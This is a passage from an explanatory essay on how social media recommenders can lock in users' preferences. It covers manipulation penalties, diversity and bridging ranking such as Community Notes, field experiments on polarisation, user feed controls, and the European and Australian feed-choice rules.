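A large D means that people are choosing things they would have valued much less if their preferences had developed safely. Carroll and colleagues use two safe comparisons: the user's initial preferences, u_0, and "natural" preferences, u_t^nat, which are those the user would develop if a recommender picked items at random. The recommender then maximises:

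expected sum over time of (x_t · u_t + ν₁ × x_t · u_0 + ν₂ × x_t · u_t^nat)

The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two, weighted by ν₁ and ν₂, reward items that the user would also have valued under their initial or natural preferences. This is equivalent to subtracting the two distances from engagement. In the simulations, all three terms count equally, which amounts to subtracting one-third of each distance.

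Nobody can observe natural preferences directly, so the method estimates them:

1. The designers collect records of what users saw and chose, preferably under several different recommenders.
2. They train a model to infer each user's current preferences from this history. To check it against real choices, they must assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. They simulate the same users with a random recommender, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next one.
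4. They average many such runs to estimate how preferences would have drifted.

The random recommender stands in for an ideal that nobody can test, a person who can see and absorb everything on offer and decide freely how to change. "Safe" changes are those the designers are fairly willing to trust, not necessarily good ones. A recommender that causes very different changes needs investigation, though some of those changes will turn out to be harmless.

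Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users whose behaviour became more predictable in certain regions of preference. This gave recommenders a reason to push users there. The results show the total value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Planning ahead | Planning ahead with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
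| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but the simulated users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty reversed this, and it worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on estimated behaviour instead of giving it access to the simulated users.

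The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company probably wouldn't, although engagement was only 8% lower than with the short-sighted recommender. The evaluation also favoured the penalty, because the researchers judged the recommender by the same measures they had trained it on. They designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens on real platforms.

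### Who decides which changes are unwanted

Penalising shifts away from users' initial preferences could itself cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues give the acceptance of slavery as an example of a locked-in belief. A recommender in 1800 that treated its users' initial views as safe would have counted a conversion to abolitionism as a deviation and recommended less abolitionist writing. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which is one reason they add the natural baseline.

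The natural baseline is less rigid, but it isn't neutral. A random feed reflects what the platform contains, so if most posts take one side, the baseline will too. It can also produce strong preferences. In the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, giving Alice equal numbers of blue and green posts for ten rounds would raise her blue score from 0.20 to 0.94 and lower her green score from −0.10 to −0.72. In the engagement-ranked feed, her green score fell only to −0.24 because she saw fewer of the posts she disliked.

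The penalty would not move Alice away from a blue feed either. After ten engagement-ranked rounds, the three-part score would be 1.27 + 0.20 + 0.94 = 2.41 for a blue post and −0.24 − 0.10 − 0.72 = −1.06 for a green one. All three terms favour blue because she preferred it from the start. The penalty discourages a recommender from turning people in a new direction, but does much less to stop it from pushing them further in the direction they already lean, which is the kind of change Lamerton's argument is about.

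Users may be poor judges of how a recommender has changed them, because a successful manipulation could also make them approve of the result. Leaving the judgement to designers seems less fair, however, and Epstein and colleagues leave open whether a feed should follow its designers' values, the average user's or each individual's. Until someone has a good answer, the distance measure seems more useful as a warning than as a target. A platform could use it to find recommenders that change users unusually fast, then have people examine what changed.

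### Why testing on past clicks favours the past

Whatever target a platform chooses, it has to decide whether a new recommender is better than the old one. Researchers usually test this on stored data, by hiding some of the items a user clicked on and checking whether the new model would have recommended them. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, argue that this rewards models for reproducing past behaviour. A user may have clicked on an item because an earlier recommender put it at the top, and a model that recommends a better item gets no credit if the user never saw that item.

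After ten rounds, 95% of the posts in Alice's feed are blue, and she likes 85% of those. The other 5% are green, and she likes 32% of them. Blue posts therefore make up 98% of her likes, so a model that recommends only blue posts will look almost perfect in the test.

Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for this by giving more weight to reactions to items that the old recommender seldom showed. Each like for a green post would count 1/0.05 = 20 times, and each like for a blue post about 1.05 times. On average, this recovers the true rates of 32% and 85%. But the correction becomes unreliable when green posts are very rare, because the result then depends on a handful of likes. If their share falls to zero, it fails completely because, as Said and colleagues point out, no weighting can reveal how someone would have reacted to an item they had no chance of seeing.

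Researchers can instead ask users or experts to judge items that the old system did not show, though this is slow and hard to do on a large scale. A platform can also collect the missing evidence in the feed. To find out whether Alice still likes some green posts, the platform has to keep showing her a few, even when it predicts that she will prefer blue ones.

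## Ranking for diversity and for approval across groups

A recommender that maximises predicted likes or survey answers will rarely show Alice a green post. Diversity objectives change this by rewarding variety in the feed. Bridging-based ranking instead rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

### Building a varied list

Most diversity methods leave the prediction model alone and rearrange its output. A well-known rule is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed for search engines in 1998. It builds the list one item at a time, always picking the remaining item with the highest value of:

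λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule ranks by relevance alone, and lower values give variety more weight.

Suppose a recommender has to choose three of five posts for Alice, with λ = 0.6. Any two of the three blue posts have a similarity of 0.9. The green post criticises blue, so it covers the same subject and has a similarity of 0.5 to each blue post. The woodworking video has a similarity of 0.1 to every other post.

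| Post | Relevance | Score in step 1 | Score in step 2 | Score in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue post 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 (chosen) | | |
| Blue post 2 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 (chosen) |
| Blue post 3 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Green post | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Woodworking video | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.23 (chosen) | |

In step 2, for example, blue post 2 scores 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.15. Ranking by relevance alone would have given Alice three blue posts. The diversity rule replaces one of them with the woodworking video, which lowers the average relevance from 0.85 to 0.73. Her feed is more varied, but it still contains no criticism of blue.

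Setting λ to 0.5, or measuring similarity by opinion rather than subject, would bring in the green post instead of blue post 2. If measuring by opinion lowered the green post's similarity to the blue ones to 0.1, the green post would score 0.26 in step 2 and take second place. The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal for lock-in, because a measure that compares topics can penalise an objection for being about the same thing as the claim it answers.

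Platforms can also mix in some posts at random. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes experiments in which people's beliefs often moved towards the views they saw repeatedly. It proposes adding randomness to recommendations while leaving users some control.

### Matching the range of a person's interests

Calibration aims for a feed that reflects a person's interests in the right proportions. If 70% of the films someone has watched are comedies and 30% are documentaries, a calibrated list of ten has about seven comedies and three documentaries. Ranking by relevance might return ten comedies. The re-ranking step subtracts a penalty for the mismatch, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

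penalty = sum over categories of p × log(p/q)

Here p is a category's share of the person's history and q is its share of the list. The penalty is 0 for a list of seven comedies and three documentaries, and 0.15 for nine comedies and one documentary. It is infinite for ten comedies, so practical versions keep q slightly above zero.

Calibration protects a person's smaller interests, but it relies on a history that the feed has already influenced. In Alice's first round, 65% of her feed was blue. She liked 65% of the blue posts and 42% of the green ones, so blue posts made up 74% of her likes. If the platform calibrated each round to her likes in the previous one, her feed would become 74% blue, then 82%, then 87%, even if her tastes never changed. Calibrating instead to how often she likes each kind of post when she sees it would keep the feed at 61% blue, though neither method would introduce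 her to anything new.

### When everyone gets the same variety

Both methods treat each user separately, so they can't guarantee variety across a population. Suppose a music service has 300 songs in three genres and recommends the biggest hit from each genre to every listener. Each person's list covers all three genres, but the other 297 songs are never recommended. This is an extreme case of the diversity paradox, in which individual and collective diversity move in opposite directions.

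Commonality measures whether a whole public encounters certain kinds of culture. The idea comes from public broadcasting, which tries to serve minorities while giving a country shared experiences. Editors choose categories they think everyone should know, such as songs in a minority language. The measure estimates the probability that every user will become familiar with those categories.

Suppose four listeners each have a 50% chance of getting to know some minority-language songs. Commonality, the chance that all four do, is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If two listeners are certain to get to know the songs and the other two never will, the average is still 50%, but commonality is zero. A service that recommends these songs only to people who already like them can therefore do well on average exposure but badly on commonality.

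Shared exposure could reduce lock-in, because people can question one another's ideas only if they have encountered them. It could also increase lock-in if everyone encounters the same few works, so it needs to be combined with diverse sources. Recommending the same song to everyone may not be enough to start a discussion, because personalised playlists don't tell listeners which songs they have in common. Some countries pursue similar aims through cultural quotas. The European Commission considers TikTok's efforts to diversify its feed inadequate.

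### Whether corrections survive retraining

A diversity rule affects what people choose, and the recommender then trains on those choices. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated this loop over about 50 rounds. In each round they retrained the recommender, re-ranked its lists and had every simulated user pick one of 30 recommended items at random. They tested calibration by popularity instead of genre, and a method called xQuAD, which includes more of the less popular items.

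Without these corrections, almost every algorithm tested concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time. On a dataset with 571,531 film ratings, both corrections kept reducing the bias towards popular items throughout the simulation, but only at high strengths (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On a dataset with fewer ratings per user, the corrections sometimes had little effect.

Holzleitner and colleagues applied the corrections in every round, so their results show that retraining doesn't necessarily cancel corrections that stay in place. The results don't show whether the benefits would last if the platform removed the corrections.

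*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on that question from a field experiment on a large short-video platform. In a campaign to discourage late-night viewing, the platform chose users at random and, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted videos in which celebrities urged people to get some sleep. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

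Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, those users had few chances to correct the mistake. The campaign gave them a chance, and the recommender kept showing them related videos afterwards. The platform's records of what people saw and watched fit this explanation.

The result is partly encouraging for diversity measures. A few weeks of extra green posts could reveal that Alice still likes some of them and change her feed long after the boost ended. But the recommender learned to increase viewing, the opposite of the campaign's aim. If Alice reacted badly to the green posts, the same process would teach it to show her even fewer. Platforms therefore need to check both how people respond during an intervention and what their feeds contain long after it ends.

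### How Community Notes finds agreement

A varied feed can still be full of posts that the other side finds insulting or useless. Bridging-based ranking addresses this by favouring items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

The best-known use of a bridging algorithm is Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Contributors write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The algorithm then selects which notes to show publicly. Meta also uses a bridging algorithm for its notes, according to the paper *Community Notes* (2025).

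Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm under the system's original name. It converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts each one as follows:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line.

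The algorithm works out contributors' positions from their ratings, without anyone labelling them left-wing or right-wing. It starts with positions close to zero and adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the ratings well. Contributors who rate notes alike end up near one another. If a contributor and a note are on the same side of zero, f_u × f_n is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

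The fit also includes a penalty that pulls the numbers towards zero. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) sets its strength at 0.15 for i_u and i_n and 0.03 for f_u and f_n, matching X's published code. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times as strong as the penalty on viewpoint, the model attributes praise to a shared viewpoint where possible. A note therefore needs praise from both sides to get a high i_n.

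Under the thresholds in *Birdwatch*, the system publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. X now also requires, among other checks, that f_n be between −0.5 and 0.5.

In this example, two invented notes have ten ratings each. Every rater has a leniency of 0, μ is 0.35, left-wing raters are at −1, and right-wing raters are at +1. The example omits the penalty for simplicity.

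| | Partisan note | Cross-party note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Overall share who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Result under X's old majority rule (84% needed) | Published | Not published |
| i_n | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Result under bridging | Not published | Published |

For the partisan note, the model has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right:

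0.35 + i_n − f_n = 1

0.35 + i_n + f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.15 and f_n = −0.5. Another hundred approving left-wing raters would not change either value, so a large camp can't raise i_n by numbers alone. For the cross-party note, each side's average rating is 0.8, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.45.

### What happened after X switched to bridging

X replaced its majority rule with this algorithm in February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. People disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the divide between the two groups less closely, which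 is better for preventing lock-in than polite agreement would be.

Independent evaluators also gave higher scores to notes written after the change, but they judged only 160 notes and the difference was not statistically significant. The study was not a randomised experiment, and the number of contributors was growing at the time. But contributors active in both periods showed the same pattern, so new contributors can't fully explain it.

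The main drawback of bridging is that fewer notes are judged either helpful or unhelpful. Bertani and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one. Notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, while half of all reposts happen within about six hours. A feed that waited for both sides to react would have the same problem, so bridging-based feeds usually have to predict approval.

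The system also rewards conformity. New contributors can write notes only after building up a record of ratings that match the eventual consensus. This is harder for someone who is often in the minority, even for good reasons. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 paper arguing that consensus-based moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority view.

The algorithm accounts for only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found at least two. One was between left and right, and they interpret the other as a difference in how much people trust institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along the trust dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

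Some of these unpublished notes may be less helpful. Adding a second dimension to the model did not raise their helpfulness scores, but it showed that people at one end of the trust scale supported them. Designers would still have to decide whether that support should count.

### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and dozens of colleagues tested bridging and related ideas on real feeds around the 2024 US election. They selected three ranking algorithms through a competition and added two of their own. A browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, Reddit and X were about to display and reordered or removed some of them or added others. The experiment lasted six months and included 9,386 people. Each algorithm had roughly 1,300 to 1,450 users, and a control group of about 2,700 kept the platforms' own rankings.

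| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with posts that defied stereotypes of liberals and conservatives | Not significant |
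| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankers, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, about as much as it rises, on average, in two and a half years in the United States. People became warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

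The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. With ten primary outcomes, one passing the usual significance test by chance would not be surprising. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes that result less likely to be due to chance.

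Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so the claim that such rankings need not reduce engagement is best supported on X. Even on X, people with the Diverse Approval ranker spent less time.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of the difference. Bad news and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant, and both rankers added material from accounts that users did not follow.

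Only Diverse Approval was designed to measure approval across groups, as Community Notes does, but it used predictions instead of real ratings. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the lower score determined its priority. The researchers did not systematically check these scores against people's opinions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for promoting civil posts and news than for ranking by cross-group approval.

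The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform could achieve larger effects than the study's extension, which didn't work on phones, where most people use social media. Users who became less polarised would share less polarising material, and creators might write more constructive posts if the ranking rewarded them. But creators might also learn to use the words the ranking rewards without becoming more constructive.

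The same post calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. The experiment can't confirm this, because the final survey took place in January 2025, while the rankers were still running. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, although dropout was similar in all the groups.

### Demoting hostile posts

The ranker that combined bridging with demoting toxic posts resembles the one tested for ten days on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An earlier version of that paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), gives the details.

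After three days without changes, the researchers reordered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, participants who saw more of them became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). A total of 1,256 people completed the trial. Most said they had noticed no difference in their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

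In surveys shown in the feed, demoting hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4. Neither effect was significant in the survey after the trial. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but the trial was probably too small to detect modest losses.

The 2.11-degree figure covers only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5-degree figure from the Challenge also includes cooler feelings towards people's own party, so the two are not directly comparable. Both still suggest that changing the tone of political posts has a small effect on hostility. The Meta experiments in 2020, which changed the order of posts or the share of posts from like-minded sources, found no effect on hostility.

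### Agreement and accuracy

People can agree more without being right more often. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested both agreement and accuracy in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024; final version 2026).

First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 995 then stated their beliefs before and after seeing three arguments on each topic. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were forecasts that the researchers could later check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

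The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five rankings:

- **Random:** any three arguments.
- **Engagement:** the arguments with the most votes, whether up or down.
- **Personalised engagement:** the arguments with the most upvotes from people on the participant's political side.
- **Bridging:** the arguments with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** arguments that the other side liked and the participant's own side tended to skip.

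Burton and colleagues compared pairs of rankings by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 participants from each and checking which group had moved closer to agreement. Bridging beat personalised engagement ranking in 65% of comparisons on the matters of opinion, but it beat random ranking in only 35% and non-personalised engagement ranking in 38%. Bridging may therefore have done well against personalised engagement ranking mainly because it wasn't personalised.

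Intelligence-based ranking beat random ranking on group forecast accuracy in 67% of comparisons and bridging in 57%. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* says that intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 results it beat engagement ranking in only 17% of comparisons. There were only three forecasts, so one unusual topic can change the results considerably. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) stresses that the effects varied by topic.

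Participants whose feeds were ranked by personalised engagement gave them the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful, but ended up with less agreement and less accurate beliefs than participants with any of the other four rankings. A platform that chose a ranking by users' opinions of their feeds would therefore have picked the one that did worst on both agreement and accuracy.

### Why less polarisation can leave lock-in in place

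Stray's warning that opposing views can backfire has some support. Piccardi and colleagues cite one field experiment in which more content from the other party reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation. Bridging lowers this risk by choosing posts that the other side is likely to accept, but the posts that are easiest to accept may have little substance. Burton and colleagues' version, for instance, ranks an argument with ten upvotes from each side above one with 150 from liberals and 140 from conservatives. Diverse Approval partly avoids this problem by requiring a minimum score from both parties.

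The more serious risk is to ideas that few people on either side accept yet. Bridging keeps a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it doesn't help an idea that both camps reject. In the United States of 1840, the two main parties, the Whigs and the Democrats, disagreed about banks and tariffs, but both included slaveholders and neither proposed to abolish slavery. A feed that bridged the two parties would have given an abolitionist essay a low score, because most readers in both would have disliked it. A filter for hostility might have demoted the essay too, since many abolitionists condemned slaveholders and rejected compromise.

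A ranking that reduced polarisation could therefore strengthen lock-in by helping a population settle on one mistaken belief. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, this happens more easily when everyone learns from the same source than when each person has a separate one. Diverse Approval moved feeds towards a shared source because it drew its added posts from a single pool for all users. The effect was small, since most of each feed stayed the same, but a platform that ranked everything this way would connect its users much more closely.

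Bridging can also counter lock-in. People may be more willing to listen to criticism from their own side, and many of the posts that the Challenging Stereotypes ranker added were criticism of this kind. It may have been the most useful of the five rankers for correcting mistaken beliefs. But it did not significantly reduce polarisation and it made people's experience worse, so a platform that judged it by those results would drop it.

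A platform could reserve a few places in the feed, perhaps one in twenty, for well-argued posts that a small group values and most users have never seen. The experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that the recommender would learn from people's reactions and might show more of these posts to anyone who liked them. To judge whether this reduced lock-in, researchers would have to measure whether people encountered strong objections to their beliefs and changed their minds when the evidence was good. None of the experiments on bridging has measured that over more than one session.

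## Feeds that users control

Diversity rules and bridging leave the company in charge of the ranking. Users can take some of that control by pressing a button under a single post or by letting software that the platform doesn't own rank their whole feed.

| Control | What the user decides | Can predicted engagement override it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | That one post was unwelcome | Yes |
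| Reset | When the system should forget their history | Yes, once a new history builds up |
| Topic list or written instruction | Which subjects they want more or less of | Depends on the weight the platform gives the request |
| Follow-only feed | Which accounts supply the posts | Only if the platform ranks those posts by engagement |
| Custom feed | Which ranking rule to use | Only if the feed's operator uses engagement |
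| Middleware | Whose software ranks the platform's posts | Partly, if the platform picks the posts to be ranked |

### Buttons and resets

On X, blocking an account removes its posts before the scoring step. A "not interested" click has a weaker effect. It raises the predicted chance that the user will react badly to similar posts, and that prediction is one of many terms in the score.

In 2023, X gave a weight of −74 to the predicted chance that a viewer would ask to see a post less often, or mute or block its author. In the earlier example, the provocative Post A scored 0.575 and the helpful Post B scored 0.345 with the 2023 weights. If a few clicks raised the predicted chance of such a reaction to Post A from zero to 0.2%, its score would fall by 0.148 to 0.427, still above Post B's. Post B would rank higher only if the predicted chance passed about 0.31%.

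Tests of YouTube's feedback buttons have given very different results. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) used data from 22,722 people who had installed Mozilla's browser extension. "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, 2024) used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the homepage recommendations on that topic.

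The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly, which few people would do. The button may therefore work for someone persistent but do little for someone who presses it occasionally and keeps watching similar videos. Many people never press it. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users for the same paper, 44% did not know it existed. Researchers have also found TikTok's version weak.

A reset clears the recommender's history but doesn't change the user's preferences. If Alice reset her feed after ten rounds and got equal numbers of blue and green posts, she would like 85% of the blue ones and 32% of the green ones. Blue posts would make up 73% of her likes, so the recommender would soon learn the same preference again. She would at least see some green posts in the meantime.

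Instagram's reset, which Meta announced in 2024, also invites people to review the accounts they follow. Unfollowing some of them could reduce the kind of hysteresis that Gauthier and colleagues suspect on X, in which a feed's effects persist after the feed changes.

### Topic lists and written instructions

A topic list lets people ask for something their feed has never shown them, while buttons only let them respond to what it has. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which Meta launched for short videos in December 2025, lists the subjects the system has inferred a person likes and lets them ask for more or less of each or add their own. Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a similar control called "Your Algo".

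The platform has to turn a user's request for more or less of a subject into something the ranking can use. It could search for more posts on the subject, add a bonus to their scores, or remove everything on a subject the user has rejected. Only removal guarantees that the user gets what they asked for. If Alice asks for more green posts and the platform adds a small bonus to their scores, her clicks on blue posts can outweigh it. She can't tell from the screen how large the bonus is.

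A list of topics is also a poor way to ask for criticism. The best objections to blue may carry the topic label "blue", so asking for less blue would remove them too. A written instruction can be more precise, such as "show me the strongest arguments against blue". But the user then relies on the platform's language model to rate the arguments, which gives some of the control back to the company that trained and prompted it.

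In the elicitation study mentioned earlier, interviews seemed to help people describe the feed they wanted. A platform that asks follow-up questions may therefore get more useful instructions than one that offers an empty text box.

### Follow-only feeds

A follow-only feed lets users choose which accounts' posts they see. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) gives the example of someone who follows a local football club and also watches a few clips from clubs overseas. Both actions show interest, but only following is an explicit request to hear from a club again.

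Choosing which accounts to follow doesn't determine the order of their posts. If a platform ranked posts by predicted replies, the most provocative accounts a person follows would rise to the top. Newest-first ordering removes engagement from the ranking, but it favours accounts that post a lot. If someone follows 49 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 51 times a day, that one account fills just over half the feed.

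UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks people may see fewer posts from friends without an algorithm. His company has an interest in keeping ranked feeds, but friends who post rarely can easily get buried in an unranked feed, which may be part of what he has in mind.

How users discover new ideas matters more for lock-in than the order in which posts appear. A follow-only feed shows a new idea only if a followed account posts or shares it. The Liberal Party of Australia, which opposed the country's feed-choice law, complained that small businesses rely on recommendations to find customers. Someone with an unpopular but correct idea has much the same problem finding an audience. If the platform keeps suggesting accounts to follow, its recommender still influences the feed, though more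 slowly.

### Custom feeds

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed and offer it to others. When a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky sends a request to the feed operator's software, which returns an ordered list of posts. Bluesky then fetches and displays them. The rule for selecting and ordering posts can be as simple as "every post containing the word *astronomy*, newest first" or as complicated as a machine-learning model trained on likes.

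Bluesky's own engagement predictions can't reorder a custom feed, but the feed's operator can still rank posts by engagement, and users often can't see the ranking rule. They choose between feeds by reading descriptions and trying them out, so they can leave a feed more easily than they can check how it ranks posts.

Custom feeds are also less independent than their number suggests. Balduf and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, found that a single outside service, Skyfeed, hosted the large majority of them. The feeds' creators wrote the rules, but a failure or policy change at Skyfeed could have affected most of the feeds at once.

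### Middleware

Middleware would let users choose who ranks their feeds on platforms that don't offer that choice themselves. A newspaper, a church or a university could write software that ranks Facebook posts, and users could pick the one they trust.

Browser extensions already re-rank feeds on a small scale, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The researchers assigned rankers to participants at random, so the experiment shows that middleware can work but not which ranker people would choose.

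Middleware that only reorders posts depends on what the platform sends it. If Alice's platform sends 35 posts and 95% are blue, the software has only about two green ones to show her, whatever order it uses. To show her more, it needs access to the wider pool of candidates or a source of its own. The Add News ranker, for example, brought in articles from outside.

Platforms can also refuse to cooperate. Louis Barclay, a British developer, built an extension called Unfollow Everything, which emptied a person's Facebook news feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. Facebook banned him in 2021. His tool would have been an unusually direct test of whether old follows prolong old influences.

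Privacy is a better reason for caution about middleware. To rank a person's feed, middleware has to read posts by their friends, who may have agreed to share them with Facebook but not with an unknown company. Funding is another concern, because if advertisers pay for the software, the middleware company has the same reason as the platform to maximise engagement.

### How many people switch

Survey results differ on how many people would turn off recommendations. According to UA.News, almost half of Australians said they would, while about two-thirds of Generation Z would keep them. HeadTopics' *Australia Mandates Social Media Opt-Out From Algorithms* mentions a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five would turn them off.

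Behaviour on X is closer to the lower figure. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants used the chronological feed. These participants were active users who had volunteered for a study, so they do not represent the general public.

People's survey answers may change once they see the alternative. When researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in 2020, those users spent much less time on the platforms. Some people would count that as a success, and others would find the feed dull and switch back. Anika Wells, Australia's communications minister, expects that "lots of people will want to choose the algorithm" (PetaPixel, *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms*, 2026).

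How a platform offers a choice probably matters as much as what people want. From 2021, Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and far more people refused than had ever used the older opt-out setting. But refusing had no visible downside, whereas a feed limited to accounts people follow can look emptier straight away.

How a platform treats people who don't answer could matter even more. Suppose a pop-up offers recommendations to 100 users, and 30 accept, 20 decline and 50 close it without answering. Then 20 users end up without recommendations if they are on by default, and 70 if they are off by default.

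### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. Where a platform offers several options, Article 27 requires it to let users change their choice at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

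The law does not specify what the alternative must look like. TikTok met the requirement by offering videos that are popular locally and around the world. For lock-in, such a feed is much closer to the sorted list in the Music Lab experiment than to a follow-only feed, so turning off profiling can replace a personal feedback loop with a shared one.

Platforms also made the option hard to use. The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules* reports that regulators complained that opting out was not simple enough. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over this in 2025. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but they were hard to find, and users had to select them again each time they closed the app or moved to another section, because it went back to the recommended feed.

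In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom in preliminary proceedings. It held that a choice that doesn't persist undermines the autonomy the DSA is supposed to give users. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve it for users in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

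Meta had a feed without profiling, which is what the text of Article 38 requires, but the court still found that a small detail of the interface broke the law.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia's Parliament passed a stronger version of this right on 25 November 2026, as part of the Digital Duty of Care law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Wells had set out the plan in September. According to *My feed, My Way*, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People over 16 will be able to choose personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow.

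Wells told ABC News Australia that people could change their minds "over and over". She sees the right to reject recommendations as the difference from Europe, where the DSA only requires platforms to offer another feed.

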